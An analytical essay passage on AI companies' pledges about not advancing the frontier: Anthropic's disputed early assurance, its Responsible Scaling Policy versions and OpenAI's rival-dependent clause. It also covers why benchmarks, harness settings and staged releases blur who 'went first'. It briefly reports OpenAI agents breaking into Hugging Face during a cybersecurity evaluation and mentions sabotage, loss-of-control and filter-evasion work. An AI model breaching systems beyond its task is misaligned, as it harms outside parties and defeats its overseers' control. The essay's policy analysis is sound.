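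Some of the gains Anthropic published were large. On HumanEval, a programming test, Opus scored 84.9 per cent, against 74.4 for Google's Gemini Ultra and 67 for GPT-4, CIO Dive reported. But the GPT-4 score was for the original version, which was almost a year old, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had done better than the scores it listed. Defenders pointed out that the newer version beat Opus on HumanEval and on a mathematics test. It also beat Opus, by 31.0 to 27.3, on Lech Mazur's benchmark of 267 word puzzles.

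Even defenders accepted that Claude 3 Opus had a clear lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer even with a web search. Opus answered about half correctly, while specialists with doctorates in the relevant subject get 65 to 75 per cent. One commenter had argued from the scores that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it in place of GPT-4 for a day, he found it noticeably better at programming and mathematical reasoning, and concluded that it was advancing the frontier "at least a little". He stood by his original claim because he did not consider a small advance substantial.

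Critics argue that if Claude 3 did not outperform its peers, Anthropic's announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled people by suggesting that it would not push the frontier. This leaves out the possibility that Opus was slightly better than its rivals and Anthropic had only ever ruled out a meaningful advance. A small lead would be consistent with Moskovitz's version of the commitment, which includes the word "meaningfully", but would break Branwen's, which does not include it.

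The two sides were therefore often arguing about different promises. Individuals varied, but their readings of the main words were roughly these:

| Word | Critics' reading | Defenders' reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Advance" | To release a model that beats the best one available, or to advertise it as doing so | To make a large jump in capability, well beyond a lead on some tests |
| "Frontier" | The best model that the public can already use | The leading group of models, perhaps including some that rivals have not released |
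| "Release" | The step that Anthropic would delay until a rival had gone first | A decision that Anthropic would consider carefully each time, under no fixed rule |

One defender said that people had believed Anthropic intended to stay behind the frontier, but that its actual statements were closer to staying on it. This describes the August 2023 interview fairly, but the 2022 interview less accurately. Others argued that a model comparable to one OpenAI had finished a year earlier was hardly an advance, because OpenAI must have been preparing something better by then. This defence counts unreleased models as part of the frontier. Outsiders cannot see those models, so they could not have checked a promise measured against them.

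Anthropic kept running advertisements that called Claude 3 the smartest model on the market, according to a critic in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*. An opponent answered that he tended to ignore marketing because all companies exaggerate in much the same way. The critic replied that nobody could hold an organisation to anything if its public statements did not count as evidence. The critic had the better argument, because an assurance about not advancing the frontier is meant to avoid frightening competitors into moving faster, and competitors respond to a company's claims as well as its model's abilities. Amodei had also said in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't increase hype about the latest advances. The launch publicity conflicts more clearly with that published remark than Claude 3's abilities do with anything else the company had published.

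The post that started this discussion defended the release on different grounds, arguing that if OpenAI alone had the best product, it would attract most of the investment and could charge high prices, whereas several comparable companies would have to split the money and accept lower profits. But competition can also draw more money into an industry, and it gives each company a reason to release its next model sooner. In a poll cited in the replies, most respondents did not think releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Several participants said this missed their complaint that Anthropic had not done what it had led people to expect. Nobody showed that the release had made OpenAI or Google move faster.

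### The charge of misleading people

Hubinger thought the affair was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone", in which people repeated remarks about strategy until they were taken as a commitment. That may well explain the rumour among people who had never spoken to Amodei, but not what Moskovitz and Branwen reported, since both had talked to him directly. One participant who had asked around offered to bet against Hubinger's explanation.

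Another participant said Anthropic's staff might have actively spread the idea, known about the misunderstanding and left it uncorrected because it helped the company, or not realised how many people believed it. Knowingly leaving it uncorrected would be a serious fault even if nobody had lied. A reputation for restraint was valuable to Anthropic because people worried about AI might invest in it or work for it when they would have avoided another company. No public evidence shows which possibility is correct.

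Other commenters found the supposed promise so implausible that they blamed those who had believed it. One wrote that no company with hundreds of employees and billions of dollars of investment would refrain for long from advancing the state of the art. Someone replied that Anthropic was founded before ChatGPT, when much less money was at stake and such restraint seemed more realistic.

Much of the testimony would be consistent if Anthropic changed its plan. It may have intended in 2022 to let others release first, then dropped the idea once ChatGPT had set off a race. Moskovitz and Branwen would then have understood Amodei correctly, and the company would have failed by not telling them when its intentions changed. Amodei's remark in August 2023 about different strategies at different times fits this account. Hubinger did not recall any such policy from before he joined, which fits it less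 well.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct answer. One person reported that he asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it said no. He said it also told him that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If he reported this accurately, Anthropic had rejected the defence that the model's gains were too small to matter. Its answer does not establish what the policy was in 2022. Some employees later told a critic that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's practical priority for a time. By then Anthropic had a written Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its restraint mainly to how dangerous a model was.

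Later critics cite the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic's other assurances. Their possible explanations range from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to deliberate lying, and they argue that even careless communication is serious when a company is raising huge sums to build a technology it considers dangerous. They also say that Anthropic should either announce that its policy has changed or explain how its newer models, which it has routinely presented as advances, are compatible with the old policy. The request is reasonable, and the company could easily answer it. The episode is a sound reason to distrust Anthropic's private assurances, but a weaker reason to distrust its written policies, because outsiders can see when a company rewrites them.

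Israel and the United States also disagreed about what a promise meant, but Rabin and Warnke were arguing over a sentence that both governments accepted, and Warnke put the American interpretation in a letter. In Anthropic's case, the wording itself is disputed. If Moskovitz had written to Amodei describing the commitment as he understood it, the reply would probably have settled whether Anthropic had made one, but no such exchange has been published.

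## AI safety policies with conditions tied to rivals

Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023 and lists the later versions on its website (Anthropic 2026), so readers can compare them, whereas they cannot check what Dario Amodei told investors in 2022. From the start, a competitor's conduct could change what the policy required, but at first only under an exception that was unlikely to apply. Since February 2026, competitors' conduct has largely determined when the company promises to delay a model.

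### What a frontier safety policy contains

In a frontier safety policy, an AI company describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it intends to have ready by the time a model has those abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies, but the policies themselves are voluntary. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice (Anthropic 2026).

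Some of the protections stop users from getting dangerous help, for example with a biological weapon. Others stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the settings it learns in training. Both cost money and can delay a release. A rival-dependent clause ties such protections to competitors' conduct. The reasoning is that a company gives up revenue and protects few people if it holds back a model while a competitor sells an equally dangerous one.

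### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic described its early policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. A competitor's ordinary product release was far from such an emergency, so in 2023 rivals' releases had almost no effect on Anthropic's safeguards.

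The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. It allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures. The other developer did not have to be malicious or to have released anything. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

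Many readers missed this exception, partly because it was in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that. In the comments, one reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed" so that protections would be ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this had carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying". That is a fair reading of the main promise, though the footnote contradicted it. The dispute resembles the one over Anthropic's early assurances, except that this time the exception had been published.

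### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions:

- It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
- It would publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment.
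- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than those of the rival.

OpenAI's trigger is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024 because the rival must have released a system. A model that a competitor is still training or uses only internally does not count. The public acknowledgement is also an improvement on Russia's space pledge, which Moscow could regard as lapsed without telling anyone.

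The third condition matters most, and its effect depends on the kind of harm. If a rival's model will help anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, a would-be attacker can already use it, so a second model with weak filters may add little to the danger. But if each company's model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, a second model raises the total chance from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent, because the rival's recklessness does not make OpenAI's own model safer. An honest assessment would therefore seldom allow OpenAI to relax its protections against losing control of a model, but might often allow it to relax those against misuse.

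OpenAI would make that assessment itself. Its announcement did not define "comparable" safeguards or describe how OpenAI would restore the requirements if the rival fixed or withdrew its model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI later published a second document to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

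### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company called a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The largest change is that Anthropic no longer promises to stop training or releasing models whenever it cannot reduce their risk to an acceptable level. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

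Several specific requirements moved to the industry-wide list or disappeared. One was a standard of security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Another applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and required the company to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult". Even so, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

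Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These include filters, access controls and security measures. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its models, including some used only internally, with its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

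Williams and Freund observe that the rewrite reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding requirements and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with modest requirements and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches can lead to the same result when Anthropic knows exactly what its rivals are doing. But it usually doesn't know, and in that case the new policy leaves weaker protections in place than the old one did.

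### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the new policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only when "highly capable" models exist or are close. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The last row of the table is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows.

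| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
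| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a markedly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic has promised that if its rivals are ahead and all of them are careful, it will be just as careful, even if that causes delay. But one careless competitor near the front releases it from both promises to delay. Anthropic would still have to publish a Risk Report. If it justified going ahead partly by comparing its models with competitors' riskier models, it would also have to describe what it knew about those competitors and what it had done to encourage regulation.

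### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead

Anthropic does not define a "significant lead" by a number of months, a benchmark score or anything else that an outsider could measure. It also sets different standards of proof for starting a delay and for ending one. The promise to delay applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but it lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A credible rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to prevent a delay or end one.

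The company acknowledged in the appendix that it often would not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applied and would have to use its "best judgment". AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, much as governments keep quiet about their satellites.

The appendix does not name anyone to make this judgement. Under the policy's general rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, interprets the policy. That officer and the chief executive make the final decision about each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. The decision is normally reported afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report in advance if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models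 already pose similar risks. Ending a delay because a competitor had caught up would probably count as such a decision, but Anthropic could argue that its reason was only that it no longer led.

Anthropic also has mixed incentives. It benefits from telling customers that its model is the best available, but under this policy a large lead could oblige it to hold a model back. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race. If so, Anthropic may have to decide whether its lead is significant, and the people making that decision will also run the business that a delay would hurt.

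### Changes since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, contains the same three commitments about competitors. In a passage added above them in April, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The company said this clarified a freedom it already had. The passage is useful as a statement of intent but adds no duty, since any company may consider pausing.

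Another April change allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The review may be public or private, and the reviewers cannot stop a release, but a public review could make it embarrassing for Anthropic to exaggerate how close a rival was.

The promises to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has also changed. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified in July that it would not count the second test as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace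 does not suggest. But AI could then be doing much of the research at several companies before either promise to delay applied to any company's model.

Anthropic continued to work within this framework in the autumn. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an automated system for finding ways around the company's own filters as a goal completed on 6 October.

### Three designs and one invented case

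These policies and the earlier assurances take three forms. A company can promise not to go first, which is what Gwern Branwen believed Anthropic had decided in 2022. It can promise strong safeguards but allow itself to relax them once a rival has gone first, as OpenAI did in 2025. Or it can promise to delay only while it leads, as Anthropic now does.

Suppose company B releases a model that can do most of the work of AI researchers and can also help plan a biological attack. Users find a way around its filters within a day. Company A has a comparable, unreleased model and needs three more months to finish its safeguards.

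| Company A's promise | Before B's release | After B's release | If B only uses its model internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go first | Must withhold the model, however safe it is | May release it | Must still withhold it |
| Relax once a rival has gone first | Must finish the safeguards before release | May release with weaker safeguards, subject to any conditions | Must still finish the safeguards |
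| Delay only while leading | Must delay if it has a clear lead | May release without waiting | May release without waiting, if it believes B has caught up |

The promise not to go first limits when A can release a model but doesn't require any safeguards. A would have to hold back even a perfectly safe model until B went first, and could then release a model with no filters the same day without breaking its promise. Such a promise makes sense if the main worry is that each release makes competitors hurry, but it is a poor way to prevent misuse.

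Under the second design, A can release its model once it has finished its safeguards. B's release removes part of that requirement. If A has made OpenAI's promise, it must confirm what B has done, announce the change and stay more protective than B. But B's filters lasted a day, so almost any safeguards would meet that last condition. A would have to rely on its assessment of the overall risk, and might reasonably conclude that it could relax its precautions against biological misuse but not those against losing control of the model. If B then fixed its filters a month later, A's product could be the easier one to misuse.

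The third design could release A from its promise before B has done anything in public. The promise applied only while there was clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model, so it may have lapsed months earlier, when A heard that B was close. If A has Anthropic's current policy, it must still keep its existing protections against biological weapons despite B's failure. Under that policy, A has also promised monitoring, security projects and a published assessment for the model's ability to automate research, but because B's safeguards are weak, A has made no specific promise to wait.

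In this case, the second design is the most demanding before B's release, because it applies to A whether or not A is leading. The third is the easiest to escape, but it has an advantage if A is far ahead and B's release is still a year away, because A can then spend some of that year on safety without losing first place. OpenAI's clause contains no promise to use a lead in this way, although its ordinary requirements would apply.

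### The companies' argument about lone restraint

Anthropic reasons that, because the risk to society depends on every developer, dangerous models will still appear if one company pauses to build protections and the others do not. The company that paused would lose customers and staff, and with them some of its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence governments. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," Anthropic wrote in the policy. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

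According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also justified the rewrite with an argument about honesty. If passing a danger threshold forces a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to decide that no model has passed it. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out the threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for such a decision. The company could have kept the old promise and used the exception when it needed to, but Williams and Freund think that would have tempted it to argue that its extra contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Although they first reacted negatively to the change, they concluded that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one that the company would not honour.

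The argument about honesty justifies admitting that a promise is unrealistic, but it doesn't justify making the replacement so easy to escape. Williams and Freund themselves suggest unconditional promises that would burden Anthropic little, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of capability. Neither promise would give a rival the lead.

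The argument about competition is harder to assess because it depends on a prediction. Anthropic acknowledged in both the February and July versions that no company had yet paused while others continued without strong protections. The argument also depends on the careful company remaining more careful than its rivals after it has kept its place at the front.

### The critics' reply

Critics say clauses tied to rivals' conduct let the least careful developer set the standard. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change in 2026 was that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". This simplifies the policy, since Anthropic kept some protections regardless of what others do, but it is accurate for the most advanced models when a rival near the frontier is careless.

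The problem gets worse as more companies adopt such clauses. Suppose three developers each promise strong safeguards, but allow themselves to relax them if any rival releases a dangerous model with weak ones. If all three keep their promises and have no other competitors, none of them can relax first. But a fourth company with no policy can free all three from their promises by releasing such a model. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective would slow the decline in safeguards, but a company can meet it by being slightly more protective than its worst competitor. Anthropic feared that the weakest developers would set the pace if it paused, but under these clauses they can set the level of protection even if nobody pauses.

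Defenders can answer that the clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards but do not require it to. Laws, customers and employees may still hold it to stricter standards. Anthropic also promises to adopt rivals' better protections when these are affordable, which Williams and Freund welcome because it could strengthen safeguards. But that promise requires only "a significant effort", while a careless rival immediately frees Anthropic from a promise to delay. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in exchange.

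Amodei (2026) concedes part of the critics' case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He writes that Anthropic can pull others towards better practices more strongly if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that racing to the front induces other companies to race too, and that this is a poor bargain if even the best company's safety standards are inadequate. The disagreement therefore depends on two things that neither side has measured: how much better Anthropic's practices are than those of the company that would replace it at the front, and how much faster other companies move because Anthropic is there.

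### The delay of November 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as people intend). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a release delay, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it applied to training. The essay also mentions separate decisions to postpone some releases and limit staff use of one model.

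Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and he did not make it conditional on a lead or on what competitors did. Anthropic was using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. The company had shown some unilateral restraint within a year of declaring that it could not commit to doing so.

The pause seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose its position because of a six-week pause.

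The postponement may also have had little benefit. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He expected more from a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. He estimated that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the six-week postponement. Even so, they suggest that November was a weak test of Anthropic's argument, which concerns pauses long enough for rivals to overtake it.

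In the longer term, Amodei wants legislation that would apply to every American developer. He proposed that the government should be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, and that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Such rules would remove much of the reason for clauses that depend on rivals within the United States, since no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring the rules. The proposal also partly addresses a complaint by Williams and Freund, who had written earlier in the year that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

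The same difficulty remains between countries. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and to seek an international agreement with China. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

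## What being first would mean for an AI model

An AI company can promise not to go first, reserve the right to relax safeguards after a rival has gone first, or promise to delay only while it is leading. All three require some way to tell when a rival's model has arrived. A company can have a model for months before outsiders hear of it, and can then make it available in steps. If two companies treat different steps as the model's arrival, each can truthfully accuse the other of going first.

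### From training to published weights

A model could count as introduced at any of five points. The earliest is the end of training, when the company has weights with the abilities in question. The company may then use the model itself, perhaps to write software or do research. It may give access to chosen customers, and later to anyone who signs up. Some developers also publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model.

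These steps can follow one another quickly. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave some organisations access that day and said paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

The table matches each point with the nearest step for a bomb and for a space weapon. These matches are inferred from how the pledges work, and some are loose.

| AI model | Nuclear weapon | Space weapon |
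|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Assembled, untested and unannounced | Built, still on the ground |
| Used inside the company | Tested in secret | Launched, not acknowledged |
| Open to chosen customers | Announced, but few outsiders can check it | Acknowledged in general terms |
| Open to everyone | Tested and announced | Acknowledged, with details that others can check |
| Weights published | No close match | No close match |

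Even the end of training is hard to date. Developers train a model in stages, and it may already have most of its abilities before the last one. American officials worried in 1969 about an Israeli bomb that was complete except for its "last wire", and an AI company could similarly describe a very capable model as unfinished.

A capability that a model lacks may depend on changes to the software around it rather than to the model itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two such changes for an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its reasoning from one move of a puzzle game to the next. The other, as The Decoder explains, summarised the earlier part of a long session instead of cutting it off. The model's score tripled without retraining.

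Testing is the weakest match. Other countries may detect a nuclear explosion, and Rabin held that a test turned a device into a weapon. But AI companies test their models constantly and in private, leaving no record outside the company. Internal use is closer to launching a satellite weapon without acknowledging it, because the model is already doing work. The American weapons announced in September 2026 had likewise been in orbit for an unknown time.

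Publishing a model's weights goes further than any act the two pledges rule out. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a state handing out finished bombs. A company that sells access to a model can cut a customer off, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### What a pledge about release leaves out

Suppose company A promises not to be the first to release a model above a certain level of ability. It trains such a model in January and uses it to help build a better one, which is ready in August. In September, company B releases a model just above that level. A can release its August model the next day without breaking its promise. The public would see a sudden jump well past B's model, though A had been preparing it for eight months.

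Israel's pledge, as Rabin defined it, also did not restrict possession, and neither did Anthropic's early plan, as Gwern Branwen described it.

But a model used inside a company can help build its successor, whereas a stored bomb does nothing except perhaps deter. A pledge that covers only release therefore leaves out more in AI than Israel's pledge did, because a company could keep it and still widen its lead every month.

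OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the choice of step can matter. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold, called High, for models that could considerably speed up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company calling Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" that meets this threshold. He also notes that OpenAI had been using the GPT-6.2 models internally. The word "externally" leaves open whether an earlier model had met the threshold without leaving the company, though OpenAI may simply have wanted to be exact.

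A pledge about release would still limit some dangers. Customers can't misuse an unreleased model, and competitors may hurry less if they don't know it exists. But the pledge wouldn't prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is testing it. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR investigated such a case, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

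### Gemini 4 Carbon, first for three weeks at most

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) presented it as the company's strongest model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points and first place on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company compiles from nine tests. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry on a software listing site, Google at first gave access only to some people who defend computer networks, and planned to add trusted partners gradually. It promised everyone else access "as soon as possible".

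Thirteen days later, on 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Suppose another company had promised not to go first with a model as strong as Carbon, and Google was the only rival to watch.

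| What counts as going first | When Google's action would have freed the other company |
|---|---|
| Finishing training | Before 28 October, on a date that outsiders don't know |
| Using the model internally | Probably before 28 October, again on an unknown date |
| Giving access to chosen customers | The week of 28 October |
| General release | 10 November |
| Publishing the weights | Not yet |

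Thirteen days is more than half of the longest time Carbon could have been in first place, though a gap that short would hardly matter to Israel or Russia. If either of the newer models came out before 10 November, Carbon was never the best model available to the general public, and Google was first only if access for chosen customers counts.

The same problem had come up a month earlier with Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records that the model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on 30 September, when Argon, too, was open only to selected users. Google had caught up with OpenAI only if a restricted release counts.

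A combined score also hides the fact that different models lead on different tests. Carbon came first in four of the nine tests. On a separate measure of how well models work as programming agents, it was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis placed it below Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, none of which led the main index. A company that wanted to show that another had already gone first could have chosen from many tests.

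Which model ranks first also depends on the settings. Users can set how much effort many models spend on a task, and more effort usually costs more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted in late November that Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, it tied with its closest competitors at 62. On a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were tied.

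A pledge could name a fixed score instead of a rank, but the meaning of that score changes when the index is revised. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index on 4 September, earlier than planned, because the frontier was "moving so quickly". It released an entirely new version on 27 October, the day before Carbon's launch. Argon scored 50 on the new version, nine points less than Carbon. It had scored 53 a month before, and the model had not become any worse. Under a pledge that named 52 points but no version, Google would have crossed that threshold in September and been back below it in October.

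The September revision also removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because models had become too good at it for their scores to distinguish them. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus's score of about 50 per cent on GPQA questions was the best evidence that it advanced the frontier.

### One test with two answers

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rest by trying things. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number a person needs on a first attempt. A model scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

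The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses two setups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions, much like the two settings OpenAI had recommended. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in the adapted one.

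Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100 per cent, but only in the adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2. Google's Argon had a wider gap between the two setups, scoring 97.5 per cent in the adapted one and 49.8 in the standard one.

If a pledge named a score on this test, the first company to reach it with one of these four models would depend on both the score and the setup.

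| Score named in the pledge | First in the adapted setup | First in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra |
| 75% | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, with Fable 5.2 |
| 90% | OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra | Nobody |
| 100% | OpenAI, with GPT-6.2 Astra | Nobody |

The setup makes no difference at a threshold of 60 per cent, but at 75 per cent OpenAI and Anthropic could each cite genuine results to say that the other went first. The comparison is also incomplete, because Fable 5.2 might do much better with a setup adapted to it. The programmer Simon Willison similarly observed in September that an earlier model, Fable 5, had no published result to compare with Astra's 99.9.

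OpenAI had argued in July that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software along with the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a common setup, The Decoder reported. Each position suits a different pledge. If the worry is what a model can do in the hands of its users, the higher score matters more, since users will choose the better software. A common setup is fairer for a pledge about who leads.

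Outside programmers complicate this further. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that had the model express each game's rules as a program and check that program against what happened. In July, using two existing Claude models, they reached about 99 per cent on the public version of the games. ARC Prize had not verified the result, and no single model achieved it, because the method ran some games again with the second model and kept the higher score. Even so, a released model can pass a threshold later without any action by its developer. Anthropic could then have gone first because of software that other people wrote. Israel and Russia do not face this problem, because an outsider's idea does not make a stored warhead more powerful.

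### Mistaken triggers

A company that has promised to wait must judge what its rivals have done, and it will sometimes be wrong. If two states each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other had acted, they would have about a 45 per cent chance of going twenty years without either making that mistake. AI companies have new models to judge several times a year, so it makes more sense to measure their risk per quarter. At 2 per cent per quarter, two companies' chance of avoiding the mistake would fall to about 45 per cent in five years.

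More companies make a false trigger more likely.

| Companies with the pledge | Chance of no false trigger in one year | Chance of no false trigger in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 45% |
| 4 | 72% | 20% |
| 6 | 62% | 9% |

The 2 per cent is invented, but people have made this kind of mistake with real scores. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a widely repeated comparison set its 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the higher score came from the adapted setup and the lower from the standard one, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With both models in the standard setup, the difference was 55 points rather than 92.

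Whether this would have caused a false trigger depends on the terms of the pledge. A company waiting for a rival to pass 75 per cent in the standard setup would have been wrong to consider itself free. If the threshold had been 60 per cent, the company would have been right to consider itself free, even though the comparison it relied on was flawed.

Errors like this are unlikely to be independent, because every company reads the same headlines. If all the companies always erred together, the chance of avoiding a false trigger for five years would be 67 per cent, however many companies there were. That is better than any five-year figure in the table. But a mistake would release every company from its pledge at once, and none would notice that the supposed first mover had done nothing.

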